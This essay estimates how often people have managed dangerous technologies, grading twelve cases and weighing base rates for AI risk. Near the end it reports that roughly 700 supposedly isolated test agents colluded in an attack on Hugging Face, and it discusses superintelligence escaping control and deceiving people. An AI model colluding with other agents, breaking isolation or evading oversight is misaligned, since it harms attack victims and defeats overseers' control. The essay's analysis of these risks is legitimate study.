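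An analyst who insists on a single class should at least include past societies that succeeded as well as those that collapsed. Four of the twelve modern cases are successes, a success rate of 33%. Adding Easter Island, the Maya and Mesopotamia as failures lowers the rate to 27%, and then adding Tokugawa Japan and Tikopia as successes raises it to 35%.

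## Disasters cited by pessimists and successes that go unnoticed

Most of the disasters that pessimists cite are much more recent than the fall of the Maya cities. A well-known set appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence, an AI better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if a company built it with today's methods. Their main argument is that training gives AI systems goals that nobody intended. They use the historical disasters to explain why clever people would build something so dangerous.

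### Ignored warnings

Pessimists answer that people have often minimised catastrophic risks. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes a passage on the Chernobyl reactor and the *Titanic*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that when authorities insist a disaster cannot happen, people struggle to believe in it even after it has begun. The chapter containing that passage also has a parable about Thomas Midgley, who insisted that leaded petrol was safe.

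*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, adds more examples. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded. Isaac Newton poisoned himself with mercury, and Midgley with lead. The tobacco industry's defenders used the work of the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker who died of colon cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that long-term smokers get this cancer 39% more often than other people, and that there is a decent chance smoking killed him. On that figure, smoking causes about 28% (0.39 / 1.39) of colon cancers among long-term smokers, so it probably did not cause his.

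The case of Thomas Midgley is enough to show that an intelligent engineer can believe in a deadly product. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that it is "not all that rare" for enthusiastic engineers to harm themselves with their inventions. Checking that claim would require counting the engineers who worked on dangerous things and came to no harm.

The Chernobyl accident also has to be compared with the total time reactors have operated. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, wrecked five reactor cores. That is about one core for every 4,000 reactor-years, a rate nobody could work out from Chernobyl alone, whether or not it is acceptable.

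*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) objects that historical analogies can mislead, especially for a technology with no clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling a superintelligence to building space probes, running nuclear reactors and defending computers against hackers, all fields in which mistakes are hard to correct. Kraus credits them with admitting in the supplement that other comparisons make the problem look easier. He says their remark that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks" would take a book of its own to assess. That remark is a claim about *s*, the share of real dangers that people manage, and their examples can't establish it.

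### Failed forecasts

In response, the Guardian's review of the book cited failed predictions of doom, including Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument that population would outgrow the food supply, warnings about the Year 2000 bug, and Yudkowsky's own forecast about nanotechnology.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, and concludes that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World Redux* (2025) describes warnings from the 1970s, when the European politician Sicco Mansholt wanted to penalise large families, and notes that the predicted catastrophes never came.

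Several of these are poor examples of false alarms. Nuclear war could still happen, and global warming is under way. Human Progress notes that pollution has fallen sharply in rich countries, but this is another example of the preparedness paradox, since pollution fell partly because governments passed laws against it after people raised the alarm.

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected people to misuse it unless a superintelligence came first. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, quotes this forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. The date was wrong, but the rest of the forecast remains untested because nobody has built the technology. Garfinkel adds that in 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team to build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010,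 though the team had described this as only a guess.

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. One reader of the post that linked to his essay asked why he hadn't made a fair list instead. It's a reasonable complaint, but Garfinkel only wanted to show that people shouldn't trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of other intelligent people who have studied the subject. One person makes a limited number of major forecasts, so two or three bad ones are a sizeable part of that person's record, whereas two or three failed prophecies are a tiny part of all those made throughout history.

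### Miller's thirteen risks

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026), by the economist James Miller, contains a much longer list of disasters. It describes thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with past cases in which a similar pattern did serious harm. For the danger of a more capable agent seizing power, Miller cites Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and rabbits in Australia. For the danger of people coming to depend on a system too much to switch it off, he cites banks that governments had to rescue and the insecure 1989 protocol that still directs traffic between the internet's networks. For goals that drift, he cites Harvard, which Puritans founded to train ministers.

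Miller chose these cases because of how they ended. In 1528, nine years after Cortés landed in Mexico, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived. Miller also cites the Scramble for Africa, but Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence. In reply to a comment, Miller agreed that the essay "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

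He wrote it with extensive help from an AI system, which makes lists like this easy to produce. With the same help, an optimist could probably find precedents for thirteen ways superintelligence might go well.

The best defence of Miller is that a precedent only has to show that a kind of failure is possible. He says he wrote the essay to show people who dismiss worries about superintelligence as fantasy that similar things have already happened. His cases do this well. The bank rescues, for example, are evidence against the view that people can always switch off a harmful system because they have the legal power to do so.

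How often such failures happen is a separate question. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that stories convey a risk well but predict the future badly, because most are too specific to be probable and their chains of causes are too simple. Miller sometimes forgets this difference. In his conclusion, he says that history has shown the roles people are taking on to be "fatally exposed", which is a claim about what usually happens to people in those roles. To support it, he would need to include the Ethiopians.

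### Coffee, Rutherford and Szilard

Scott Alexander examined the optimists' version of this mistake on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had argued online that people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried to work out how anyone could find it convincing. He noted that the argument was doubtful even for coffee, because kings had feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and some revolutionaries did organise in them.

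Alexander thought that an example of a mistaken fear could show that fears can be wrong, but that this refutes only people who are completely certain that AI is dangerous, and there are few of those. The example might also remind listeners of many other panics. That would help only if panics were more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco and lead, and Alexander thought nobody had shown this. Mazur's verdicts cover old alarms but not the dangers people ignored.

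Alexander's third suggestion explains what is wrong with both sides' examples. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. A war may have a hundred such factors, and each side is bound to be ahead on some of them. The tanks are slight evidence for a Russian victory if the speaker picked that factor at random. They are almost no evidence if he went looking for a Russian advantage, because he would have found one whether or not Russia was likely to win.

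The same reasoning can be put into numbers for dangerous technologies. Suppose it is equally likely that people fail to control 20% of them or 60%. A case drawn at random that turns out to be a failure favours the higher figure by 3 to 1. Someone who looks through *n* cases for a failure will find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

where *f* is the share of failures. With three cases to look through, the chance is 49% if *f* is 20% and 94% if it is 60%, so finding a failure favours the higher figure by only about 2 to 1. With 50 cases, a search is almost certain to succeed either way, and the example is worth nothing. A writer with the whole of history to look through has far more than 50.

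Alexander then realised that he had once admired an argument of the same kind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to tell how the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. Leó Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper the next morning and thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after Rutherford spoke. Russell uses the story to warn people against being sure that superintelligence is impossible.

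Russell's story shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, which was already well known, but not how often they are wrong. Scientists have called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Events also moved more slowly than the story suggests. Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a chain reaction, and chemists did not discover that uranium atoms could be split until December 1938. The story is still a useful warning against complete certainty, as Alexander says, but that is a weak conclusion.

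In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gave one example against always acting on warnings of disaster and one against always ignoring them. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force to prevent a disaster that did not come. In early 2020, commentators called the threat of a pandemic speculative when the new coronavirus was already spreading beyond control in China.

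### Airliner accidents

Lists of disasters include plenty of plane crashes but rarely mention how safe flying has become. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra published estimates in 2024 of the risk of death each time a passenger boards a commercial flight anywhere in the world:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
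| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk of dying on a flight fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century. About five billion passengers now board flights each year. At the rate of the 1970s, more than 14,000 of them would die, compared with about 365 at the most recent rate. The difference overstates the number of lives saved, since fewer people would fly if it were that dangerous. The improvement is uneven, and the risk in the least safe group of countries was still more than thirty times that in the safest.

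Much of the improvement in airline safety came from studying crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner in service, broke up in the air within three months of each other. British engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights the cabin burst, because metal fatigue had cracked it near the corner of an opening. Later designers could allow for such fatigue. Under international rules, accident investigations are now meant to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame, which gives pilots and manufacturers less reason to hide what they know.

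Airlines also learned to study near misses. In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. In 1976 the American government set up a system that lets pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Many countries still have no similar system for laboratories.

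Investigation doesn't explain all of the improvement, because jet engines were more reliable than piston engines, and radar and simulators improved too. The system can also fail. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the model keep flying, although American regulators estimated internally that it could crash about 15 more times over its lifetime without a fix. A second one crashed five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people.

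Airliner accidents count as "controlled late". People greatly reduced the danger, but mainly by learning from crashes that killed tens of thousands, and some of those crashes, like the one near Washington, could have been avoided with knowledge that somebody already had. Calling the accidents "prevented" would be too generous, and calling them "not controlled" would ignore a 39-fold improvement because some risk remains.

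Miller includes air traffic control among his harmful precedents. He says it runs on fragile, ageing equipment that authorities can't replace all at once, because grounding flights would cost too much. He is right, and it is a good example of dependence on an old system. But flying became much safer over the decades in which controllers used the same equipment, so an optimist could cite air traffic control as a success.

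### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of gene-splicing until someone had assessed the risks.

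About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to handle the risks of recombinant DNA research. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

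No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research. Admirers of the Asilomar conference credit the scientists' restraint, while critics such as James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause on some experiments, came to think the danger was imaginary. The lack of an epidemic under strict rules is consistent with both views, as was the lack of major failures from the Year 2000 bug after extensive repairs.

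The NIH tested the fear that recombinant DNA could make bacteria dangerous by putting the genes of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposing mice to the bacteria. In results published in 1979, the bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. Within a few years, the agency had also relaxed its rules to exempt most routine experiments. Laboratories have since done an enormous number of these without causing an epidemic. If the routine work had been as dangerous as some people feared, trouble should have appeared after the rules were relaxed.

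There is also good evidence that other gene-splicing can be dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that the mousepox virus killed even many vaccinated animals after they added a single gene to it. Soviet weapons scientists reportedly used gene-splicing to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. The organisers at Asilomar had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

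The right grade for the recombinant DNA case is "danger disputed". Fears about the routine experiments, which worried Berg and his colleagues most, now look largely mistaken, though nobody could have known that in 1975 without testing. Fears about the most dangerous experiments were reasonable, and researchers still argue about which ones to allow. A grade of "prevented" would require evidence that an accident was likely without the rules, and nobody has shown that.

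Even if the danger was small, Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can hold off on research they want to do. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for long, since the pause was short and most of the people involved expected to resume work soon.

### Why routine safety leaves little record

Tens of millions of airline flights land safely each year and no investigator writes a report about why, while a crash leads to an inquiry, lawsuits and sometimes a film. Many measures that prevent crashes become so ordinary that people don't think of them as responses to danger. For example, most passengers don't connect the rounded corners of cabin windows with the Comet crashes of the 1950s.

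Bridges are an even clearer case because people no longer think of them as a dangerous technology. In 1907 a bridge under construction near Quebec collapsed and killed 75 workers. Engineers had noticed the steel bending but did not stop the work in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say engineers today aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and they use this standard to show how reckless AI companies are by comparison. The comparison is fair, but bridges are also a case of people making a deadly technology safe, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't include them among their examples of how people respond to danger.

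Suppose people manage 70% of real dangers, and a failure is ten times as likely as a success to become notorious, so *k* in the formula for selective citing is 0.1. Successes then make up 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.3), or 19%, of a list of notorious hazards. Someone reading the list would think that people fail about 80% of the time, when the true failure rate is 30%.

A researcher could look for unnoticed successes in engineering standards and safety codes, which cover dull hazards such as those from boilers, lifts and electrical wiring. But engineers mostly write codes for dangers they already know how to reduce, so a list drawn from them would overrepresent successes.

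## Calculating a base rate from the twelve cases

The twelve graded cases include some that optimists like to cite and some that pessimists prefer. Tallying the grades gives a rough success rate, but that rate depends heavily on which grades count as success.

### The grades

| Case | Grade | Main doubt | Other grades someone could defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | Prevented | The ozone hole formed before governments agreed on cuts | Controlled late |
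| Leaded petrol | Controlled late | Its use might have declined anyway as catalytic converters spread | None |
| Asbestos | Controlled late | Several large countries still use it | Not controlled |
| Tobacco | Controlled late | It still kills more than 7 million people a year | Not controlled |
| Laboratory escapes | Not controlled | Most known accidents infect nobody | Held so far |
| Nuclear war | Held so far | Nobody knows how much of the peace was luck | None |
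| Year 2000 bug | Danger disputed | Much cheaper repairs might have been enough | Prevented |
| Nuclear proliferation | Held so far | The verdict depends on whether the yardstick is Kennedy's forecast or the treaty | Prevented; not controlled |
| Climate change | Not controlled | The hottest projections now look less likely | Held so far |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Not controlled | Most infections still respond to drugs | Held so far |
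| Airliner accidents | Controlled late | Airlines want safe aircraft, so the risk may not be a hard one | None |
| Recombinant DNA | Danger disputed | Nobody has shown that an accident was likely without the rules | None |

People prevented one of the twelve dangers, brought four under control late, and have contained two so far. Three are still not under control, and informed people still disagree about whether the other two were serious.

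### Estimating a rate from a few cases

The simplest estimate is the number of successes divided by the number of cases, but it works badly for small samples. An optimist who cites ozone, the Year 2000 bug and nuclear war has three successes in three cases. The estimated success rate is then 100%, which would mean that people never fail.

A better method starts with a range of beliefs about the success rate and updates them as cases come in. Let *p* be the true rate. Statisticians often start from a distribution called Beta(0.5, 0.5), which gives each possible value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*^(−0.5) × (1 − *p*)^(−0.5). It treats success and failure alike, and it gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% than to rates in the middle. The chance of seeing *x* successes in *n* cases is proportional to *p*^*x* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*). Multiplying the two expressions gives another Beta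 distribution, with an average of:

estimated rate = (*x* + 0.5) / (*n* + 1)

Freitas-Groff used this rule for extinctions. It adds one imaginary case, which counts as half a success. The optimist's three successes now give 3.5 / 4, or 88%. A pessimist who cites laboratory escapes, climate change and antimicrobial resistance has no successes in three cases, which gives 0.5 / 4, or 13%.

The updated distribution also shows how uncertain these estimates are. A 95% interval usually leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the probability, but it extends to 100% if every case succeeded and to 0% if every case failed. The optimist's interval runs from 46% to 100%, and the pessimist's from 0% to 54%. The intervals overlap, so both lists are compatible with a single true rate of about 50%. At that rate, three cases drawn at random would all be successes one time in eight, and all failures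 just as often.

The usual textbook interval is worse for small samples. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*), where *q* is the observed share of successes. For three successes in three cases, this margin is zero, which implies complete certainty. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) found that the textbook interval fails much more often than most statisticians realise. For small samples it recommended either the Beta(0.5, 0.5) interval or an older one by Edwin Wilson.

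The choice of starting distribution matters when there are only a few cases. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start, the estimate is (*x* + 1) / (*n* + 2), which gives 80% instead of 88% for the optimist's list. The choice makes little difference for the full set of nine successes in twelve cases, where the two methods give 71% and 73%.

### What counts as success

The optimist's list gives an estimate of 88% only if all three cases count as successes, and ozone is the only one graded "prevented". If nuclear war doesn't yet count as a success and the disputed Year 2000 bug is left out, the list has one success in two cases, and the estimate is 50%.

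The base rate is meant to measure how often people manage real dangers, so disputed dangers need a separate rule. If the fears about recombinant DNA were baseless, the case doesn't belong in the reference class, and if they were sound, people prevented the harm. An analyst can therefore leave disputed dangers out or count them as prevented harms, but has no reason to count them as failures.

The table gives results for six definitions of success. The intervals come from a table that Brown and colleagues published for samples of up to 30 cases.

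| Grades that count as success | Disputed dangers | Successes | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevented | Left out | 1 of 10 | 14% | 1% to 38% |
| Prevented | Counted as prevented | 3 of 12 | 27% | 8% to 53% |
| Prevented, held so far | Left out | 3 of 10 | 32% | 9% to 61% |
| Prevented, controlled late | Left out | 5 of 10 | 50% | 22% to 78% |
| Prevented, held so far, controlled late | Left out | 7 of 10 | 68% | 39% to 91% |
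| Prevented, held so far, controlled late | Counted as prevented | 9 of 12 | 73% | 47% to 92% |

The estimates range from 14% to 73%, although the grades are the same in every row. The highest figure depends on the generous grades for asbestos and tobacco. If both count as "not controlled", the last row becomes 7 of 12, or 58%, with an interval from 31% to 82%.

Regrading one case changes the estimate by 1 / (*n* + 1), or 8 percentage points for twelve cases and 9 for ten. Changing the definition of success affects every case with a particular grade at once. Four cases are graded "controlled late", so counting late control as success adds 36 points to the ten-case estimate.

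The definition of success also affects the base rate more than all the doubts about individual cases combined. If only "prevented" counts, a pessimist who grades ozone "controlled late" and leaves out the disputed dangers finds no successes in ten cases, for an estimated rate of 5%. An optimist who grades nuclear proliferation "prevented" and counts both disputed dangers as prevented finds four in twelve, for an estimate of 35%. If "held so far" and "controlled late" count too, the pessimist, who regards asbestos, tobacco and proliferation as failures, finds four successes in ten, for an estimate of 41%. The optimist, who grades laboratory escapes, climate change and antimicrobial resistance "held so far", finds twelve in twelve, for an estimate of 96%.

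The highest estimate under the strict definition, 35%, is below the lowest estimate under the generous one, 41%. Two people could agree about every case and still get very different base rates, if one counts only the cases where people acted before the main harm and the other counts every case where they eventually coped.

### Why twelve cases cannot settle it

The intervals account for chance variation only if the cases are a random sample, and these twelve are cases that people argue about. If a success was twice as likely as a failure to become a talking point, the formula for selective citing lowers the estimate of 73% to 58%. If a success was half as likely, the formula raises it to 84%. The same corrections change the strict estimate of 14% to 7% and 24%, respectively. Nobody knows which correction is right, or even whether the estimates should go up or down.

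Some of the cases also share causes. The makers of leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes used similar tactics to delay regulation, and the same few governments decide much of what happens in both nuclear cases. Related cases provide less information than independent ones, so the intervals are too narrow.

Each case also counts equally, however much is at stake. If a nuclear war began tomorrow, the most generous estimate would fall only from 73% to 65%, because one of the twelve cases would change from a success to a failure. Weighting the cases by the harm they threaten would fix this, but the estimate would then depend mostly on nuclear war, whose outcome nobody knows.

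Narrowing the interval to about 10 points on either side of a 50% estimate would take roughly 100 cases. Grading the 18 alarms that Mazur judged valid would narrow it less. If nine of them were successes, the interval would still run from 28% to 72%.

### Freitas-Groff's classes

Two researchers avoided the problem of grading by counting how often disasters happened, because a disaster is easier to define than a danger that people managed.

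Freitas-Groff compared superhuman AI with five kinds of past event to estimate the risk that it would cause human extinction within fifty years. He gave the most weight to the arrival of more capable species, followed by other alleged threats to humanity.

| Class | What he counted | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable species | Share of other species that died out | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
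| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance that each ends humanity | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions so far, which is none | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems to date | Serious incidents, scaled up to eight billion deaths | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects, such as car recalls | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |

The ranges are wide partly because of how he built each class. About half of very large animal species died out after humans arrived. He knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven living species of great ape, so he divided 50% by eight to get about 6% for a typical great ape. Dividing 50% by 450, the approximate number of primate species, gives 0.1% for a typical primate. The estimate is therefore 450 times higher if AI is like humans than if it is like a typical primate.

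The result also depends on the method of averaging the classes. An ordinary average of his fifty-year figures is about 4%. A geometric average of the odds, which gives very small estimates much more influence, is about 0.03%. This is one reason his overall range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is so wide.

The class of inventions, made up of historic inventions for which he could imagine a story ending in extinction, is the closest to the twelve cases. He thought his estimates for this class should perhaps serve as an upper limit, because they ignore other evidence such as humanity's long survival.

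He also calculated how high the risk could be before an unbroken record became very surprising. If each invention had a chance *p* of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* of them would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 1% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

For 81 inventions, *p* is about 5.5%, and for seven it is 48%. So if humanity has faced only about seven inventions of this kind, its survival doesn't rule out even a 40% risk of extinction from each one at that standard of proof. No list of past inventions could include one that caused human extinction, but if Thomas is right about observer selection, the absence of extinctions still counts as evidence.

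Subtracting his figures for inventions from 100% gives a survival rate of 94% to 99%. This is compatible with the 14% to 73% for the twelve cases because the two rates measure different things. A count of extinctions would include leaded petrol and cigarettes as successes because humanity survived them. It would also include inventions that were never dangerous, along with those that people worked hard to control.

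The class of consumer products has the opposite problem. A recalled car counts towards the risk, although a recall also means that someone noticed a defect and acted on it. Some recalls come after deaths and others before anyone has died, so a base rate for how well risks are managed would have to separate them.

Freitas-Groff also estimated that a superhuman AI would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources. This is far higher than his estimates for extinction, mainly because the outcome is different. As with the twelve cases, the answer depended heavily on the definition of failure.

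### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, counted past disasters in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and kept the 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Eight of these were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics.

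Eleven of the seventeen happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Among disasters of this size, those with ten times the death toll were about ten times as rare. Steinhardt therefore put the risk of a disaster that kills 10% of humanity at 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. He expected AI to add another 10 percentage points over that period, based on his own judgement rather than the count.

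He thought the early part of the record was incomplete. Disasters seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Chroniclers probably recorded fewer of the earlier disasters, or their records have not survived. The count also shows a calm period since about 1960, which he attributed to better food supplies and, probably, to American power.

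Steinhardt noted that no technology had caused a catastrophe by his definition, and concluded that being a technology can't by itself raise AI's risk far above the historical rate. But his finding that no technology had caused a catastrophe depends partly on the lists he used. Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, or nearly 1% of humanity over a decade, well above his 0.1% threshold. It is missing because people don't list smoking as an event, as they do wars and famines. Steinhardt treated the absence of technological catastrophes as only one consideration. He thought AI resembled the causes of past disasters in other ways, since it can copy itself and may learn to coordinate in large groups.

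Readers of the discussion site MetaFilter raised a related objection in *The rate of catastrophes appears roughly constant over time* (2023). They doubted that anyone could separate the wars and famines of the industrial age from its technology, since railways could carry food out of a starving district as well as into it. One reader gave an example from British India. When crops failed in Bihar in 1873 and 1874, the government imported rice, and few people died. Other officials criticised the expense, and when harvests failed in southern India a few years later, the government did much less and millions died.

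A list of deadly famines includes the later crop failure but not the earlier one, which shows that people could manage the danger. Steinhardt's list was never meant to include dangers that people managed, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. If people faced 20 dangers after 1500 that could have killed 1% of humanity within a decade, and 11 of them did, they managed 45%. If they faced 200 and 11 of them did, they managed about 95%.

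## Whether the base rate carries over to AI

Applying an estimate from the twelve cases to AI assumes that AI is similar enough to those past dangers. People who agree about what today's AI systems can do still disagree about whether it is. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about whether artificial general intelligence would transform society are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than disagreements about the technology itself.

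### The case that AI has no reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on numerical estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They place predictions on a spectrum. Past coin tosses are a very reliable guide to the next one. Records of past drivers are good enough for insurers, whose estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they use. Political upheavals are harder to predict because analysts can put each one into several reference classes. They consider extinction by AI much harder to predict than any of these, since nothing like it has happened. They call the difference "a matter of degree, not kind", because the reference class problem affects every prediction.

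Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Freitas-Groff's highest estimate came from animal extinctions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these classes shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

They also doubt that a forecaster's good record helps. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a figure below 1% would vastly overstate rare risks. Yet by one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one who always gave the true probability. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI before 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the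 forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of AI models, owes them a better reason than a number nobody can justify. This is a good argument against treating Freitas-Groff's figures as measurements, but a weaker one for doing nothing, because a government that does nothing also relies on a guess about the risk, even if it never states one.

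### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rely much more on history in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to take decades to change the economy, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned them around production lines. They also argue that regulation can stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety, and cite American steamboats, meatpacking and garment factories, along with mining and early aviation.

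This is mostly consistent with their claim that extinction by AI has no reference class, because they give no probabilities, describe what they consider the median outcome, and had already accepted that the past offers qualitative insights. But AI's median outcome could resemble electricity's even if the chance of disaster were 5%, so anyone who cites electricity to show that disaster is unlikely needs a reference class.

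They come close to doing this themselves when they discuss misalignment, which means an AI acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they consider, partly because of how organisations have usually adopted technology. The industries they list are also ones in which regulation eventually worked. They do describe a counterexample, social media, where regulators have been slow and it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm. Including it makes their list fairer than most optimists' lists, but the list still doesn't give a success rate.

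### Safety through trial and error

Optimists who compare AI to engines expect people to make AI safe as they did engines, by learning from failures. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* takes a similar view of technology in general, arguing that most inventions brought both good and bad results and that the policy response made much of the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important decisions before an organisation let it make important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

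The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is partial evidence against this. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills at the time. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The harm came from testing, before anyone had trusted the agents with an important job, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had written that they saw risks arising mainly from deployment, not development.

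They could fairly reply that the isolation failed and that isolating systems properly is ordinary security engineering. OpenAI also identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack, so it could investigate and try again.

### The reply that there may be no second try

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that trial and error works only if people can still change the design after a failure. A superintelligence that had escaped control could stop people from switching it off, so they might have no chance to fix the design after the first serious failure. Engineers could learn from weaker systems, but their methods would still have to work the first time on a system that could defeat them.

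This is why Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to building space probes. In 1982, controllers on Earth sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update that accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna, and they never regained contact. They could easily have corrected this small mistake if they had been able to reach the lander. In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, Miller makes the argument from history, writing that a more capable newcomer often sets up a system that the original inhabitants cannot undo.

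Past successes may be a poor guide for AI. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) points to models of house prices before 2008, whose data included no collapse. Similarly, every AI failure that people have corrected so far involved a system too weak to prevent the correction. Successful tests are also a limited guide, because AI companies keep building more capable systems and a safe test of one doesn't show that the next is safe. By contrast, some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the first explosion settled the question.

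But the argument that there may be no second try also depends on four conditions. The system would have to be far more capable than people, run fast enough on the available hardware, and obtain resources its owners had not given it. People would have to be unable to stop it, even with help from other AI systems, perhaps because it had deceived them. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance and treats them as independent gets 41% for all four, or 6% at 50% each. These figures are probably too low, since a system far more capable than people would also find it easier to obtain resources and deceive people. The July attack gives some reason to doubt that other AI systems would help, because hundreds of agents cooperated instead of stopping one another.

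### Adjusting the base rate

Others treat a base rate as a first guess and adjust it for whatever makes AI different. Steinhardt, for example, added 10 percentage points for AI to the historical risk of catastrophe. A success rate is easier to adjust as odds.

Suppose people manage 30% of hard technological risks, close to the 32% from the twelve cases when only "prevented" and "held so far" count as success. The odds of success are then 3 to 7. If dangers with AI's features make up 40% of the managed risks but only 20% of the others, those features are twice as common among successes as among failures. The odds of managing a risk with those features are therefore twice as high, at 6 to 7, or a 46% chance. If the features were half as common among successes, the odds would fall to 3 to 14, or 18%.

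| Base rate | AI's features twice as favourable | AI's features half as favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 25% | 8% |
| 30% | 46% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 73% | 84% | 57% |

The lowest and highest base rates in the table come from applying different definitions of success to the same twelve grades, and their odds differ by a factor of about 17. Judging AI's features to be twice as favourable rather than half as favourable changes the odds by a factor of only 4. Choosing the definition of success therefore probably deserves more care than assessing AI's features.

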